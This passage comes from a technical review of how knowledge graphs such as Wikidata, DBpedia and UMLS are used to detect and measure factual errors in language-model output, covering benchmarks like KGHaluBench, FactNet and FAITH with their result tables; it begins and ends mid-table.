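| YAGO, with examples | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.84 / 0.02 |
| YAGO, web evidence | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.91 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 | 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.93 / 0.02 |
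| DBpedia, plain question | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.31 | 0.63 / 0.33 | 0.79 / 0.34 | 0.78 / 0.37 |
| DBpedia, with examples | 0.85 / 0.35 | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.89 / 0.20 | 0.81 / 0.38 |
| DBpedia, web evidence | 0.79 / 0.38 | 0.74 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.39 | 0.82 / 0.38 | 0.80 / 0.39 |

Web evidence helped every model on FactBench. It helped GPT-4o mini most because that model had rejected many true facts when judging them from memory. On DBpedia the results were mixed, and Gemma2's score for true facts fell from 0.85 to 0.79. Shami and colleagues suspect that relevant pages were harder to find for DBpedia because its sample has 1,092 kinds of relation, compared with 10 in FactBench and 16 in YAGO.

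The scores for YAGO's false facts are close to zero, partly because only about 14 of the 1,386 facts are false. When nearly every fact is true, even a moderate rate of false alarms means that a model flags far more true facts than false ones. Gemma2's scores with web evidence imply that it rejected roughly 200 true facts and caught perhaps three false ones. The paper attributes the low scores to a bias towards answering "true", but that can't be the whole explanation when Gemma2 rejected so many true facts.

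The vote rarely did better than the best single model, and the choice of tie-breaker made little difference. The models tended to be right and wrong about the same facts, so voting could seldom correct their errors.

The open models took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per fact for the plain question, 0.5 to 0.9 seconds with examples, and 1.6 to 2.9 seconds with web evidence. These times exclude collecting the web pages, which took about six minutes per fact. The team collected the pages once and saved them so that other researchers can repeat the experiment with the same evidence.

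FactCheck tests stored facts against web pages, while a knowledge-base checker uses stored facts to test text. Both give a model a similar task, which is to decide whether a short statement agrees with the evidence provided. FactCheck's results are therefore a good reason not to let a small model judge from memory, and not to expect much from a vote among similar models. The scores don't carry over, because a knowledge-base record is shorter and cleaner than ten web pages, and because FactCheck's models had to answer "true" or "false" and couldn't leave a fact undecided.

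FactCheck's models also date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably recall more facts, and GPT-5's results with altered references suggest that they follow evidence better. But on a related task, a newer model still missed many errors even when given the right graph.

### KG-Guard

That task is answering questions from a knowledge graph. A model receives a question, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and a small part of the graph around Australia, and has to pick the entry that answers the question. In *KG-Guard*, Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026) built a detector for wrong picks. They count any pick that isn't among the dataset's correct answers as a hallucination, including when the model ignored the graph, misread it, or never received the right entry.

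KG-Guard works in four steps:

1. It turns the names of the entries and relations into vectors, and marks which entries the question mentions and which ones the model picked.
2. It adds the question to the graph as an extra node, linked to the entries that the question mentions.
3. A graph neural network passes information along the links, so that each entry's vector also reflects its neighbours and the question.
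4. A small classifier estimates the probability that each picked entry is wrong.

The team tested it on Llama-4-Scout's picks for three question sets. WebQSP contains real search queries, and ComplexWebQuestions contains harder questions built from templates. Both use Freebase, an older knowledge graph. PUGG is in Polish and uses Wikidata. Even with part of the graph in its prompt, Meta's Llama-4-Scout got 49% of its picks wrong on WebQSP and about 72% on the other two. The table gives F1 scores for detecting the wrong picks.

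| Method | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the same labels | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten repeated answers | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with the graph | 55.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout as judge, with the graph | 36.7 | 60.2 | 68.8 |
| Flagging every pick | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

WebQSP is the most informative of the three datasets, because on the others a program can score 83.5 by flagging everything. KG-Guard beats flagging everything by 16 points on WebQSP but by less than one on PUGG. It still ranks picks from most to least suspicious much better than chance on all three, so a user can choose a stricter or looser threshold.

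Neither language model did well as a judge. GPT-5-mini flagged picks cautiously. Even when it was also given Llama-4-Scout's reasoning, it found only 45% of the wrong picks on WebQSP, though 85% of the picks it flagged were wrong. Llama-4-Scout did worse than random flagging when it judged its own picks on WebQSP, presumably because it repeated the reasoning that had led to them.

Sawczyn and colleagues then told Llama-4-Scout which picks KG-Guard had flagged and let it try again, up to five times. The share of questions with a completely correct answer rose by about 17 percentage points on each dataset, mostly after the first retry. Retrying can't help when the right entry is missing from the part of the graph the model received.

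KG-Guard needs labelled examples, and its developers trained a separate detector for each combination of answering model and search method. It judges selected entries rather than free text. It is therefore better suited to a system that already answers from a knowledge graph than to checking model output in general.

### Shared sources and shared errors

The tested model, the checking model and the knowledge base may all contain information from Wikipedia. Suppose a Wikipedia article gives the wrong birth year for a minor politician. An editor copies the year into Wikidata, and both models learn it in training. When the tested model gives that year, the checker marks the claim as supported, which makes the tested model look more accurate than it is.

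Copying also happens in the other direction, since some Wikipedia infoboxes take their values from Wikidata. Shen and colleagues, who matched Wikidata statements with Wikipedia passages for FactNet, address the objection that this makes their evidence circular. They say that most of it consists of sentences people wrote, and that users can leave out the infoboxes because the dataset labels each piece of evidence as a sentence, an infobox field or a table cell. They also say that the shared infobox values help confirm that the matching program works.

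The labels are the most useful of these replies because users can act on them. The point about infobox values shows only that the program can find a value, not that the value has an independent source. Sentences are safer than infoboxes, but their writers may have relied on the same book or website as Wikidata's editors. Using sentences alone also lowered accuracy in FactNet's own fact-checking test from 70.1% to 66.2%, and the share of relevant evidence among the top five results fell from 83% to 71%.

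Using a checking model from another developer only partly reduces the risk of shared errors. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. In their own experiment, one model audited the evidence that other models had selected, and using an auditor from a different family didn't make the results more independent.

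Using a different source helps more than using a different model. Removing Wikipedia pages, as FactCheck does, is a good precaution, although other websites copy Wikipedia too. A program can read Wikidata's references and report separately how many supported claims rest on a source outside Wikipedia, such as a national library or an official register. A claim whose only reference is a Wikipedia edition can still count as supported, but the reader should know that the support is weaker.

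### Adding web search for undecided claims

*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that searches DBpedia first and the web only if the claim is still undecided. It links the names in the claim to DBpedia entries, fetches every triple that contains one of those entries, and keeps the five most relevant. Either GPT-4o mini or DeBERTa, a small NLI model, then gives a verdict. If the verdict is "undecided", GPT-4o mini turns the claim into three to five search queries, and the checker judges the claim again using the five best snippets from Google.

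The team tested it on 1,000 claims from FEVER, a set of human-written claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia.

| Evidence | Model that gives the verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| DBpedia | DeBERTa | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| DBpedia | GPT-4o mini | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Web | DeBERTa | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Web | GPT-4o mini | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
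| DBpedia, then web | DeBERTa, then GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DBpedia, then web | GPT-4o mini for both | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| DBpedia, then web | GPT-4o mini, then DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The model that checks claims against DBpedia triples matters more than the one that checks them against web snippets. If DeBERTa wrongly labels a claim as contradicted in the DBpedia step, the error is final because the claim never reaches the web search. The whole system then does worse than a web search alone. A small model in the DBpedia step should settle a claim only when the match is very clear.

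GPT-4o mini may outperform DeBERTa on the same triples partly because of memory, since it scored 0.80 without any evidence. Measuring how much memory contributes would require a test with altered records.

Kolli and colleagues removed FEVER's undecidable claims from this test, in which accuracy was 93%. With those claims included, accuracy was 70%. Some of the difference may come from errors in FEVER's labels. The team examined 150 claims that FEVER marks as undecidable but for which the checker had found evidence. In over 70% of cases, at least one of two human annotators considered the evidence sufficient, though the two often disagreed.

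Searching the web only for undecided claims saves a lot of time. One version of the checker needed the web for about 23% of claims. If each search took six minutes, as in FactCheck, checking 1,000 claims one after another would take about 100 hours with a search for every claim, and about 23 hours with searches only for the undecided ones.

A contradiction can come from an outdated record. If a company appointed a new chief executive last week, Wikidata may still list the old one, and a checker that searches the web only after an undecided verdict will reject a true claim. *Large language model-based knowledge creation verified by knowledge graphs and news articles* (Wilberg, 2025) used both Google Search and Wikidata to check claims about Fortune 500 executives, and reached an average F1 score of 0.86. For offices, jobs and other facts that change, it is sensible to search the web after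 a contradiction too.

The main pairings compare as follows:

| Pairing | Cost per claim | Repeatability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small NLI model with lookup | One query and a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer | Complete, if the model and the copy of the knowledge base stay fixed | Little memory to fall back on, but all the evidence comes from one source |
| Strong language model with lookup | One query and at least one model call | The query is repeatable, but verdicts can change when the provider updates the model | May answer from memory, so it needs the test with altered records |
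| Knowledge base first, web for the rest | As above, plus several searches for undecided claims | Partial, unless the checker saves the pages it used | Can bring in outside sources, though some will have copied Wikipedia |

A lookup can also filter a model's output. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to propose triples and a program to discard any it couldn't verify in Wikidata, which left 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. Discarding unverified triples made sense because the aim was to collect reliable facts, not to score the model.

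### When the knowledge base adds little

For a strong model that can search the web, adding a knowledge base often improves accuracy only slightly. In the FEVER test, GPT-4o mini scored 0.91 with web search alone and 0.92 with web search and DBpedia, a difference that could be due to chance. FEVER also favours DBpedia, because both draw on Wikipedia.

*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* describes a system that runs on GPT-4o. It starts with Wikidata, and the model then chooses whether to fetch more facts, search the web or give a verdict. The paper reports balanced accuracy for versions of the system with some parts switched off. Besides FEVER and AVeriTeC, it uses HOVER, whose claims need evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles, and LIAR-New, a set of political claims.

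| Evidence | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata only | 72.3% | 56.3% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Web only | 79.6% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Both, without the model choosing the steps | 85.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Full system | 91.9% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 73.2% |

The full system differs from the web-only version in that it uses Wikidata, lets the model choose the steps, and has instructions tuned on examples from FEVER and HOVER. The fairest measure of Wikidata's contribution is therefore the difference between the second and third rows. Adding Wikidata raised the score by 5.8 points on FEVER, made almost no difference on HOVER and LIAR-New, and lowered the score by three points on AVeriTeC. These scores need some caution because the paper's main results give different figures for the full system, 72.8% on HOVER and 81.3% on LIAR-New.

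Political and news claims often concern statements, events or statistics that Wikidata doesn't record, so it is unsurprising that the web does better there.

A small model can check claims through web search. *ClaimCheck* (2025) describes a system that uses a model with 4 billion parameters for every step, from planning the searches to writing the report. A tight budget for models is therefore not enough reason to choose a knowledge base over web search.

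A knowledge base is worth adding when somebody has to check thousands of similar claims, when others must be able to repeat the result, or when the claims involve details it stores precisely, such as the year of an award. To find out whether it is worth adding to a particular project, a developer can run the checker with and without it on the same hand-labelled claims and look at those where the verdicts differ. If the knowledge base corrects about as many verdicts as it spoils, the only reasons left to keep it are speed, cost and repeatability.

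## Testing models with questions built from Wikidata

A tester can also start with a stored fact, turn it into a question, and compare the model's answer with the stored value. From (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw), a program can write "Where was Marie Curie born?" and accept "Warsaw". Because the entry and property are already known, the program doesn't have to extract a claim or search for them.

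The program still has to recognise the right answer under another name, and the tested model has to identify which entry the question is about. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, and included the publication year, 1996, to prevent confusion with other books of the same title. The stored answer was Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel called *Choke*.

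Such a test covers only what the knowledge base holds. If Curie's record leaves out her move to Paris, the test cannot include a question built from that fact. *Beyond Questions* describes a related problem called availability bias, in which a test made of preset questions measures only the knowledge its designers thought to ask about.

### How KGHaluBench builds a question

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, describe a test that generates new questions from Wikidata for each run. It builds a question in four steps:

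1. The program draws a random sample of entries and keeps those whose type is on a fixed list, such as people, businesses and paintings. It considers the rarer types first, so that people don't fill most of the test.
2. It lists the entry's facts, drops unsuitable relations such as images and official websites, and picks three of the rest at random. If fewer than three remain, it moves on to another entry.
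3. It fetches the entry's Wikipedia description and seven measures of popularity, including page views, the length of the article and the number of Wikidata statements. It skips any entry for which one of these measures is missing.
4. It asks the tested model for an overview of about 200 words that must include the three details. To show which entry it means, it adds a person's years of birth and death, or the type of any other entry.

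One published example is a request for an overview of Robin Williams (1951–2014), including his occupation, place of birth and children. The model also receives separate instructions to decline if it doesn't know the subject well enough.

Only about 30 million of Wikidata's roughly 118 million entries have a Wikipedia article, so the third step probably removes most entries. The test's subjects are therefore better known than a purely random sample would be.

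Some runs will still contain harder questions than others. The program estimates each question's difficulty as

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*Q* − *P*)))

where *P* is the entry's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, *Q* is the average difficulty of the three relations, and α sets how sharply the result changes. The team estimated the weights behind *P* and *Q* from 51,000 answers by 34 models. It then multiplies a model's accuracy by the difficulty of its questions relative to the average. If they were 5% harder than average, its accuracy rises by 5%.

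This weighting had little effect across all the models in the main test. It lowered average accuracy from 45.30% to 45.25% and the typical spread between runs from 2.57 to 2.45 points. The estimated difficulty correlated only moderately with the models' real scores (−0.40, where −1 would be a perfect match).

### Grading an answer

A small language model first checks whether the tested model tried to answer. If the tested model declined, it gets one point out of three. Otherwise, the program compares the answer with the subject's Wikipedia description, with similarity of meaning counting for 70% of the score and shared words for 30%. The program treats an answer that scores below a set threshold as describing something else and gives it no points.

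Answers that pass this filter go on to the fact check. For each of the three stored facts, a language model writes the fact as a sentence, and an NLI model judges whether the answer entails it. If it does, the tested model gets a point. This settles 28% of facts. For almost all the others, Llama 3.1 8B classifies the fact as stated, contradicted or not mentioned in the answer. For the 1% of facts that Llama finds in the answer but the NLI model marked as contradicted, another language model chooses between the two verdicts.

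Suppose a question asks for Marie Curie's place of birth, spouse and doctoral advisor, and the record contains Warsaw, Pierre Curie and Gabriel Lippmann. A model answers, "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, studied radioactivity with her husband, Pierre. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903." A real answer would be longer but would be graded the same way.

| Detail | What the grader finds | Points |
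|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | Stated | 1 |
| Spouse | Stated | 1 |
| Doctoral advisor | Not mentioned | 0 |
| Date of the chemistry prize | Not part of the question, so not checked | – |

The answer gets two points out of three. The missing advisor adds to the model's hallucination rate, although the answer contains no claim about him. The false date of the prize doesn't count at all.

Counting an omission as a failure makes sense when measuring knowledge, since the model was explicitly asked for the detail, but less sense in a hallucination rate, because leaving out a fact is different from getting it wrong. Llama already separates "contradicted" from "not mentioned", so the test could report them separately with little extra work.

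Robertson and colleagues compared the grader's fact check with the judgments of nine master's and doctoral students. It agreed with them on 87.7% of 405 facts, compared with 79.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the same role. The students judged only whether an answer stated the fact, so these figures don't reflect errors in Wikidata.

The filter agreed with the students on 79.2% of 495 answers at a stricter threshold than the one the team preferred. The published percentages imply the following counts.

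| Threshold | Agreement | Good answers rejected | Answers about something else accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 79.2% | 55 of 205 | 48 of 290 |
| 0.700 (preferred) | 78.0% | 11 of 205 | 98 of 290 |

The lower threshold is better despite its slightly lower agreement, because a rejected answer loses all its points, while an answer about the wrong subject will usually fail the fact check anyway.

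### KGHaluBench's results

Each of 25 models was tested ten times, with 150 questions per run. The table shows nine of the models. The filter column gives the share of attempted answers that failed the comparison with Wikipedia, and the last column gives the share of facts that were wrong or missing in the answers that passed.

| Model | Weighted accuracy | Declined | Failed the filter | Facts wrong or missing |
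|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4 | 63.7% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.6% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 2.0% | 14.2% | 27.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.4% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.7% | 36.9% | 10.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.6% | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 2.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% |

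Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 declined about 10, failed the filter on 7 and reached the fact check on 83, where it stated 76% of the facts. Its two-point lead over Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 could be due to chance. Scores typically vary by about 2.5 points between runs, so the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

Robertson and colleagues use the two failure rates to separate breadth of knowledge from depth. Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of answers failed the filter, compared with 12% among the larger commercial models. The share of wrong or missing facts differed less, at about 52% and 27%. Large models usually recognised the subject and lost most of their points on details. About 40% of their answers had one wrong or missing fact. That figure includes omissions, so the share with a false statement about one of the three details must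 be lower.

The point for declining a question has a large effect on the ranking. Without it, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 would score about the same, with roughly 63% of all the requested facts correct. A model that declined every question would score 33% before any weighting, and six of the 25 models scored less than that.

The scoring also encourages guessing once a model answers. Answering raises the expected score if the model would get more than one of the three facts right on average. Within an answer, the test penalizes a wrong detail no more than a missing one, so guessing does not lower the score. Anyone who uses such a test to choose a model for medical or legal questions should penalize wrong facts more than omissions.

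Declining does prevent errors. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both passed the filter on 38.8% of questions, but Llama declined far more often. As a result, it described the wrong thing, or nothing recognisable, on 30% of questions, compared with 59% for Gemma.

### FactNet's probe of 2,000 facts

Shen and colleagues used a simpler design with FactNet, their collection of Wikidata facts matched to Wikipedia text. They asked GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B one short question about each of 2,000 facts, such as when Albert Einstein was born. A program compared each answer with the stored value, allowing for different date formats, units and alternative names. The facts came in equal numbers from four types, and from three groups of languages, from those with large Wikipedias to those with small ones.

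| Language group | GPT-4o wrong | Qwen-2.5-72B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large Wikipedias | 22.4% | 27.8% |
| Medium | 35.7% | 39.2% |
| Small | 44.1% | 48.3% |

These rates more likely differ because facts from small Wikipedias concern less famous people and places than because the models know less in smaller languages. The program wrote the questions in all three groups with English names for the relations. To measure the effect of language itself, a tester would have to ask about the same facts in several languages.

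GPT-4o's error rate on the English facts also varied with the type of fact. It got 34.2% of dates and periods wrong, and 31.7% of relations between people or organisations, but only 16.5% of quantities and 12.8% of locations. Its most common errors were confusing two related entries with similar names (34% of errors) and giving the wrong date for the right person, such as a death date instead of a birth date (28%).

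The error rate for relations between people may be too high, because a program that compares each answer with a single stored fact will reject other correct answers, such as Curie's other daughter. Each model declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions overall, so neither often avoided an error that way.

FactNet also includes a test for fact-checking systems, with 90,000 claims in 18 languages. A program turns stored facts into sentences to make supported claims, and swaps in another value to make refuted ones. The remaining third use a value that the data neither supports nor contradicts. The system must find the relevant Wikipedia passages and choose the right verdict.

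One baseline, which pairs a neural search method with an NLI model, reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 65.4% using keyword search. Combining the top five pieces of evidence for each claim raised accuracy further. A model given only the claims scored 38.1%, little better than the 34% from always choosing the most common verdict. FactKG's verdicts were much easier to predict from the claims alone, with RoBERTa scoring 68%.

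Some claims that FactNet labels as refuted may be true. When the program has no known conflicting value, it picks one that isn't in the data for that subject and relation. This is safe for a date of birth, but for relations with many correct values, such as awards, it relies on the closed-world assumption that anything missing from the data is false.

### Earlier designs

The earlier tests differ mainly in which questions they ask. *Head-to-Tail* has 18,171 questions, sorted by how popular their subjects are. Half come from DBpedia and the rest from collections about films, books and research. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tries to cover all of DBpedia, with 16.9 million triples. Its system is also called GraphEval but is unrelated to Amazon's. The tested model answers only a few thousand true-or-false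 questions. A small classifier then learns to predict its other answers from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading a statement. This saves a lot of computing but doesn't work for models that outsiders can use only through an API. LLaMA-2-70B scored 0.6% for correctness and 99.3% for truthfulness because it answered "I don't know" to 88% of the sample questions.

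Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built *KG-FPQ* to test whether models notice a false assumption in a question. They changed one part of a true Wikidata triple, for example replacing New York City with Liverpool as the place where John Lennon died. Then they asked either "Did John Lennon die in Liverpool?" or "Where in Liverpool did John Lennon die?" The test has about 178,000 such questions, and each model received only those whose true version it had already confirmed.

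Models were easier to mislead when the replacement was the same kind of thing as the right answer and had its own link to the subject, as Liverpool does to Lennon. On yes-or-no questions about art, ten models rejected 70% of these false statements on average, compared with 88% when the replacement was of a different kind and had no close link. The eight models tested on open questions did worse, averaging 48% and 55% respectively. Chatbot users also ask open questions, so a score based on yes-or-no questions may be too high.

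### Newer models

The newest models in KGHaluBench's results date from August 2025, and several companies have since released much stronger ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that newer models will remember obscure facts better. Li tested 201 models on questions about increasingly obscure subjects, including 557 questions from Wikidata that asked for details such as founding years. Among open models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning had improved a great deal. A newer model may still make fewer errors because it is larger, declines to answer more often or searches the web.

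*Beyond Questions* tested 20 models in September and October 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received a name rather than preset questions and had to list everything it knew about it as triples, which a checking model compared with Wikipedia and web pages. These sources supported 67% of GPT-5.4's triples, and its triples covered 26% of the facts in the sources. The other 33% include triples that the sources neither supported nor contradicted, so they are not necessarily false.

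The same experiment included 100 names of things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait. The right response was an empty list.

| Model | Invented names it described | Triples it produced about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 |

Questions built from Wikidata can't reveal whether a model gives made-up answers about invented names, because every question starts from a real entry. A tester would have to add invented names by hand. Real names are also necessary, since a model that always declines to answer would pass a test containing only invented ones. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people.

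### Popularity bias

Models answer more accurately about famous subjects because their training data contains more text about those subjects. A model's score on any test therefore depends on how famous the test's subjects are. This effect, called popularity bias, is the main reason a hallucination rate for random Wikidata entries doesn't predict the error rate in ordinary use.

The effect is large for the film questions in *Head-to-Tail*. Sun and colleagues ranked films and film-makers by popularity and split them into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. They measured a film's popularity by its votes on IMDb.

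| Group | Share of IMDb titles | GPT-4 right | GPT-4 wrong | Llama 2 70B right | Llama 2 70B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.01% | 59.3% | 14.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Middle | 0.05% | 55.0% | 16.9% | 33.9% | 29.8% |
| Least popular | 99.94% | 10.9% | 14.7% | 10.7% | 44.9% |

If people asked about films in proportion to their votes, each group would receive a third of the questions, and GPT-4 would answer about 42% of them correctly. If the films were drawn at random, nearly all would belong to the least popular group, and GPT-4 would answer about 11% correctly. Llama 2's error rate would rise from about 34% in the first case to 45% in the second. GPT-4's error rate would stay close to 15% in both, because its response to questions about the obscure films was usually that it didn't know.

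Robertson and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that a random sample would contain too many well-known entries. That can happen if a program draws facts at random, since famous subjects tend to have more facts. If it draws entries at random, most will be obscure. In DBpedia, 83% of entries fall into the least popular group. KGHaluBench's difficulty weighting makes scores from different runs easier to compare, but doesn't make the questions more like those users ask.

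Tests can also lean towards famous subjects. Li asked GPT-5 to write questions at several levels of difficulty, but about 82% of them were in the two easiest of seven levels, whatever level Li had requested.

The form of the questions also matters. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) tested GPT-5 mini on two sets of questions whose answers are in Wikidata. Without access to Wikidata, the model got 79% right on Mintaka, which people wrote, and 31% on a set that a language model generated from random parts of Wikidata. Popularity probably explains only part of the gap, since about two thirds of the generated test questions require a chain of facts. One such question is about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild.

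### Estimating the error rate in ordinary use

A tester who knows what users ask about can correct for popularity. If *w* is the share of users' questions in a popularity group and *e* is the model's error rate on that group, the expected error rate is the sum of *w* × *e* over all groups. A company can calculate this for its own chatbot. Sun and colleagues could not do so for the public as a whole because the companies that run the main chatbots and search engines don't publish their query logs.

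The result depends on the measure of popularity. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* compares the number of stored facts that point to an entry with how often its name occurs in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 facts pointing to them, but each name occurred only once in the articles. Some entries with many page views had few stored facts. Page views are usually the better measure, since they show what people look up.

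*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) presents a program that collects all the Wikidata entries of one type that have a Wikipedia page, measures their popularity, and draws a test sample that follows a popularity distribution the tester chooses. The published example covers 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. A tester could instead use the distribution found in a chatbot's logs.

Even with the right mix of subjects, these tests differ from ordinary use. Wikidata makes it easy to ask for dates of birth, while users may want explanations or advice. A chatbot may also search the web, which the tests normally don't allow. In an open-ended answer, a model can leave out details it can't reliably supply, whereas a direct question about them encourages it to guess.

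Checking a sample of a chatbot's real answers is a better way to estimate how often it makes false claims than asking it questions built from Wikidata. Those questions are more useful for comparing two models, or two versions of one, and for finding the types of fact that each gets wrong. Both models should receive the same questions, because otherwise one may get an easier set.

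## Checking medical claims with UMLS

Medicine suits this kind of checking because UMLS already gives synonyms such as "haemoptysis" and "coughing up blood" the same identifier. Few other subjects have a comparable resource. Specialists maintain the vocabularies behind UMLS, such as SNOMED CT, which hospitals use to code patients' records.

UMLS also names its relations precisely. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) counted 1,037 relation types in the 2025AB release, such as one that links a disorder to the part of the body it affects. UMLS sorts the same relations into 13 broad categories, but a checker needs the detailed names because the broad categories put "may treat" and "contraindicated with" together as other relationships.

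Much of what a medical answer says still doesn't fit into a triple.

| Claim | Can UMLS settle it? |
|---|---|
| Haemoptysis is a symptom of bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways) | Yes, if one of its vocabularies links the two |
| Take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for this infection | No. It lists the strengths in which companies sell a drug, not the right dose for an illness |
| Metformin suits people with type 2 diabetes unless they have severe kidney disease | In part. It may hold the treatment and the exception as two separate facts |
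| Doctors now try drug A before drug B | No. It records what a drug may treat, not which drug to try first |
| Your potassium is too high for this medicine | No. That depends on the patient's test results |

Existing drug databases have similar gaps. *MEDAKA* (2025), which builds a knowledge graph from the leaflets packed with medicines, points out that these databases often lack the practical details in those leaflets. A sample of 100 leaflets yielded 3,549 facts, or about 35 per drug.

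Splitting an answer into single claims makes exceptions even harder to check. An extractor might reduce "ibuprofen is fine for your back pain as long as you've never had a stomach ulcer" to "ibuprofen is fine for back pain", losing the condition that matters for safety. *MedSNIP* (2026) therefore groups related clauses into longer snippets. Human annotators label whether each snippet is right in general and, separately, whether it is right for the patient in question. The snippets keep the exceptions, but a program can't look them up as triples.

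### Counting shared concepts

The first UMLS-based scores for model output did not use relations. *ACI-BENCH* (2023) introduced MEDCON, which compares a generated note on a doctor's appointment with one that a person wrote. QuickUMLS finds medical terms in both notes by matching strings against UMLS. MEDCON keeps the concepts from selected groups, such as anatomy, drugs and disorders, and calculates an F1 score from their overlap.

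Suppose the reference note reads "Bronchiectasis, no haemoptysis, started azithromycin" and the model writes "Bronchiectasis with haemoptysis, stopped azithromycin". Both notes contain the same three concepts, so the model gets a perfect score although two of its three statements are wrong. If it had written only "Bronchiectasis, no haemoptysis", which is correct, it would have scored 0.8.

MEDCON is still useful for finding omissions, and researchers soon applied it elsewhere. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) used it alongside measures of shared wording. *DischargeSim* (2025) calculates a similar score with scispaCy, another tool for finding medical terms.

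Matching concepts is at least better than matching words. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports an average F1 score of only 0.47 for word overlap between reference answers and rephrased versions with the same meaning. Accepting synonyms from SNOMED CT raised the score to 0.49. A correct answer in different words would therefore lose about half the marks.

All these measures need a reference text, which a chatbot's answer to a new question doesn't have. FAITH, the checker from Zhou and colleagues, doesn't need one and takes relations into account.

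### How FAITH scores a claim

GPT-4o extracts the claims in several rounds. Its instructions include five clinician-written examples, and a later prompt has it re-examine the extracted claims skeptically. In tests on two sets of annotated medical text, the repeated rounds mainly found more claims, and the skeptical re-examination mainly removed wrong ones. GPT-4o did only slightly better than GPT-4o mini, so a cheaper model would probably be good enough for this step.

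After linking the terms through UMLS's search service, the program looks for the shortest path between the claim's subject and object, because searching every path in a graph with more than 23 million relations would take too long. The score for the claim is

*W* = *S* / [ e^(α·PR(*e*₂)) / *u*(*r*₁, *R*) + … + e^(α·PR(*e*ₖ₋₁)) / *u*(*r*ₖ₋₂, *R*) + 1 / *u*(*r*ₖ₋₁, *R*) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
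| *k* | The number of entries on the path, including the claim's subject and object |
| *e*₁ to *e*ₖ | Those entries, in order |
| *r*₁ to *r*ₖ₋₁ | The relations that link them |
| *R* | The relation in the claim |
| *S* | The average similarity in meaning between *R* and the relations on the path, from −1 to 1 |
| PR(*e*) | The entry's PageRank, which is high if many well-connected entries link to it |
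| α | A scaling constant, set to 100 |
| *u*(*r*, *R*) | How closely two relations go together, based on how often they occur side by side in the graph |

To calculate *S*, the program turns the name of each relation into a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The sum in square brackets has one term for each relation on the path, so longer paths score lower. Like the 2015 method of Ciampaglia and colleagues, the formula also penalises paths through very general entries.

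Suppose that *S* is 0.8 and every *u* is 1.

| Path | Sum in brackets | Score |
|---|---|---|
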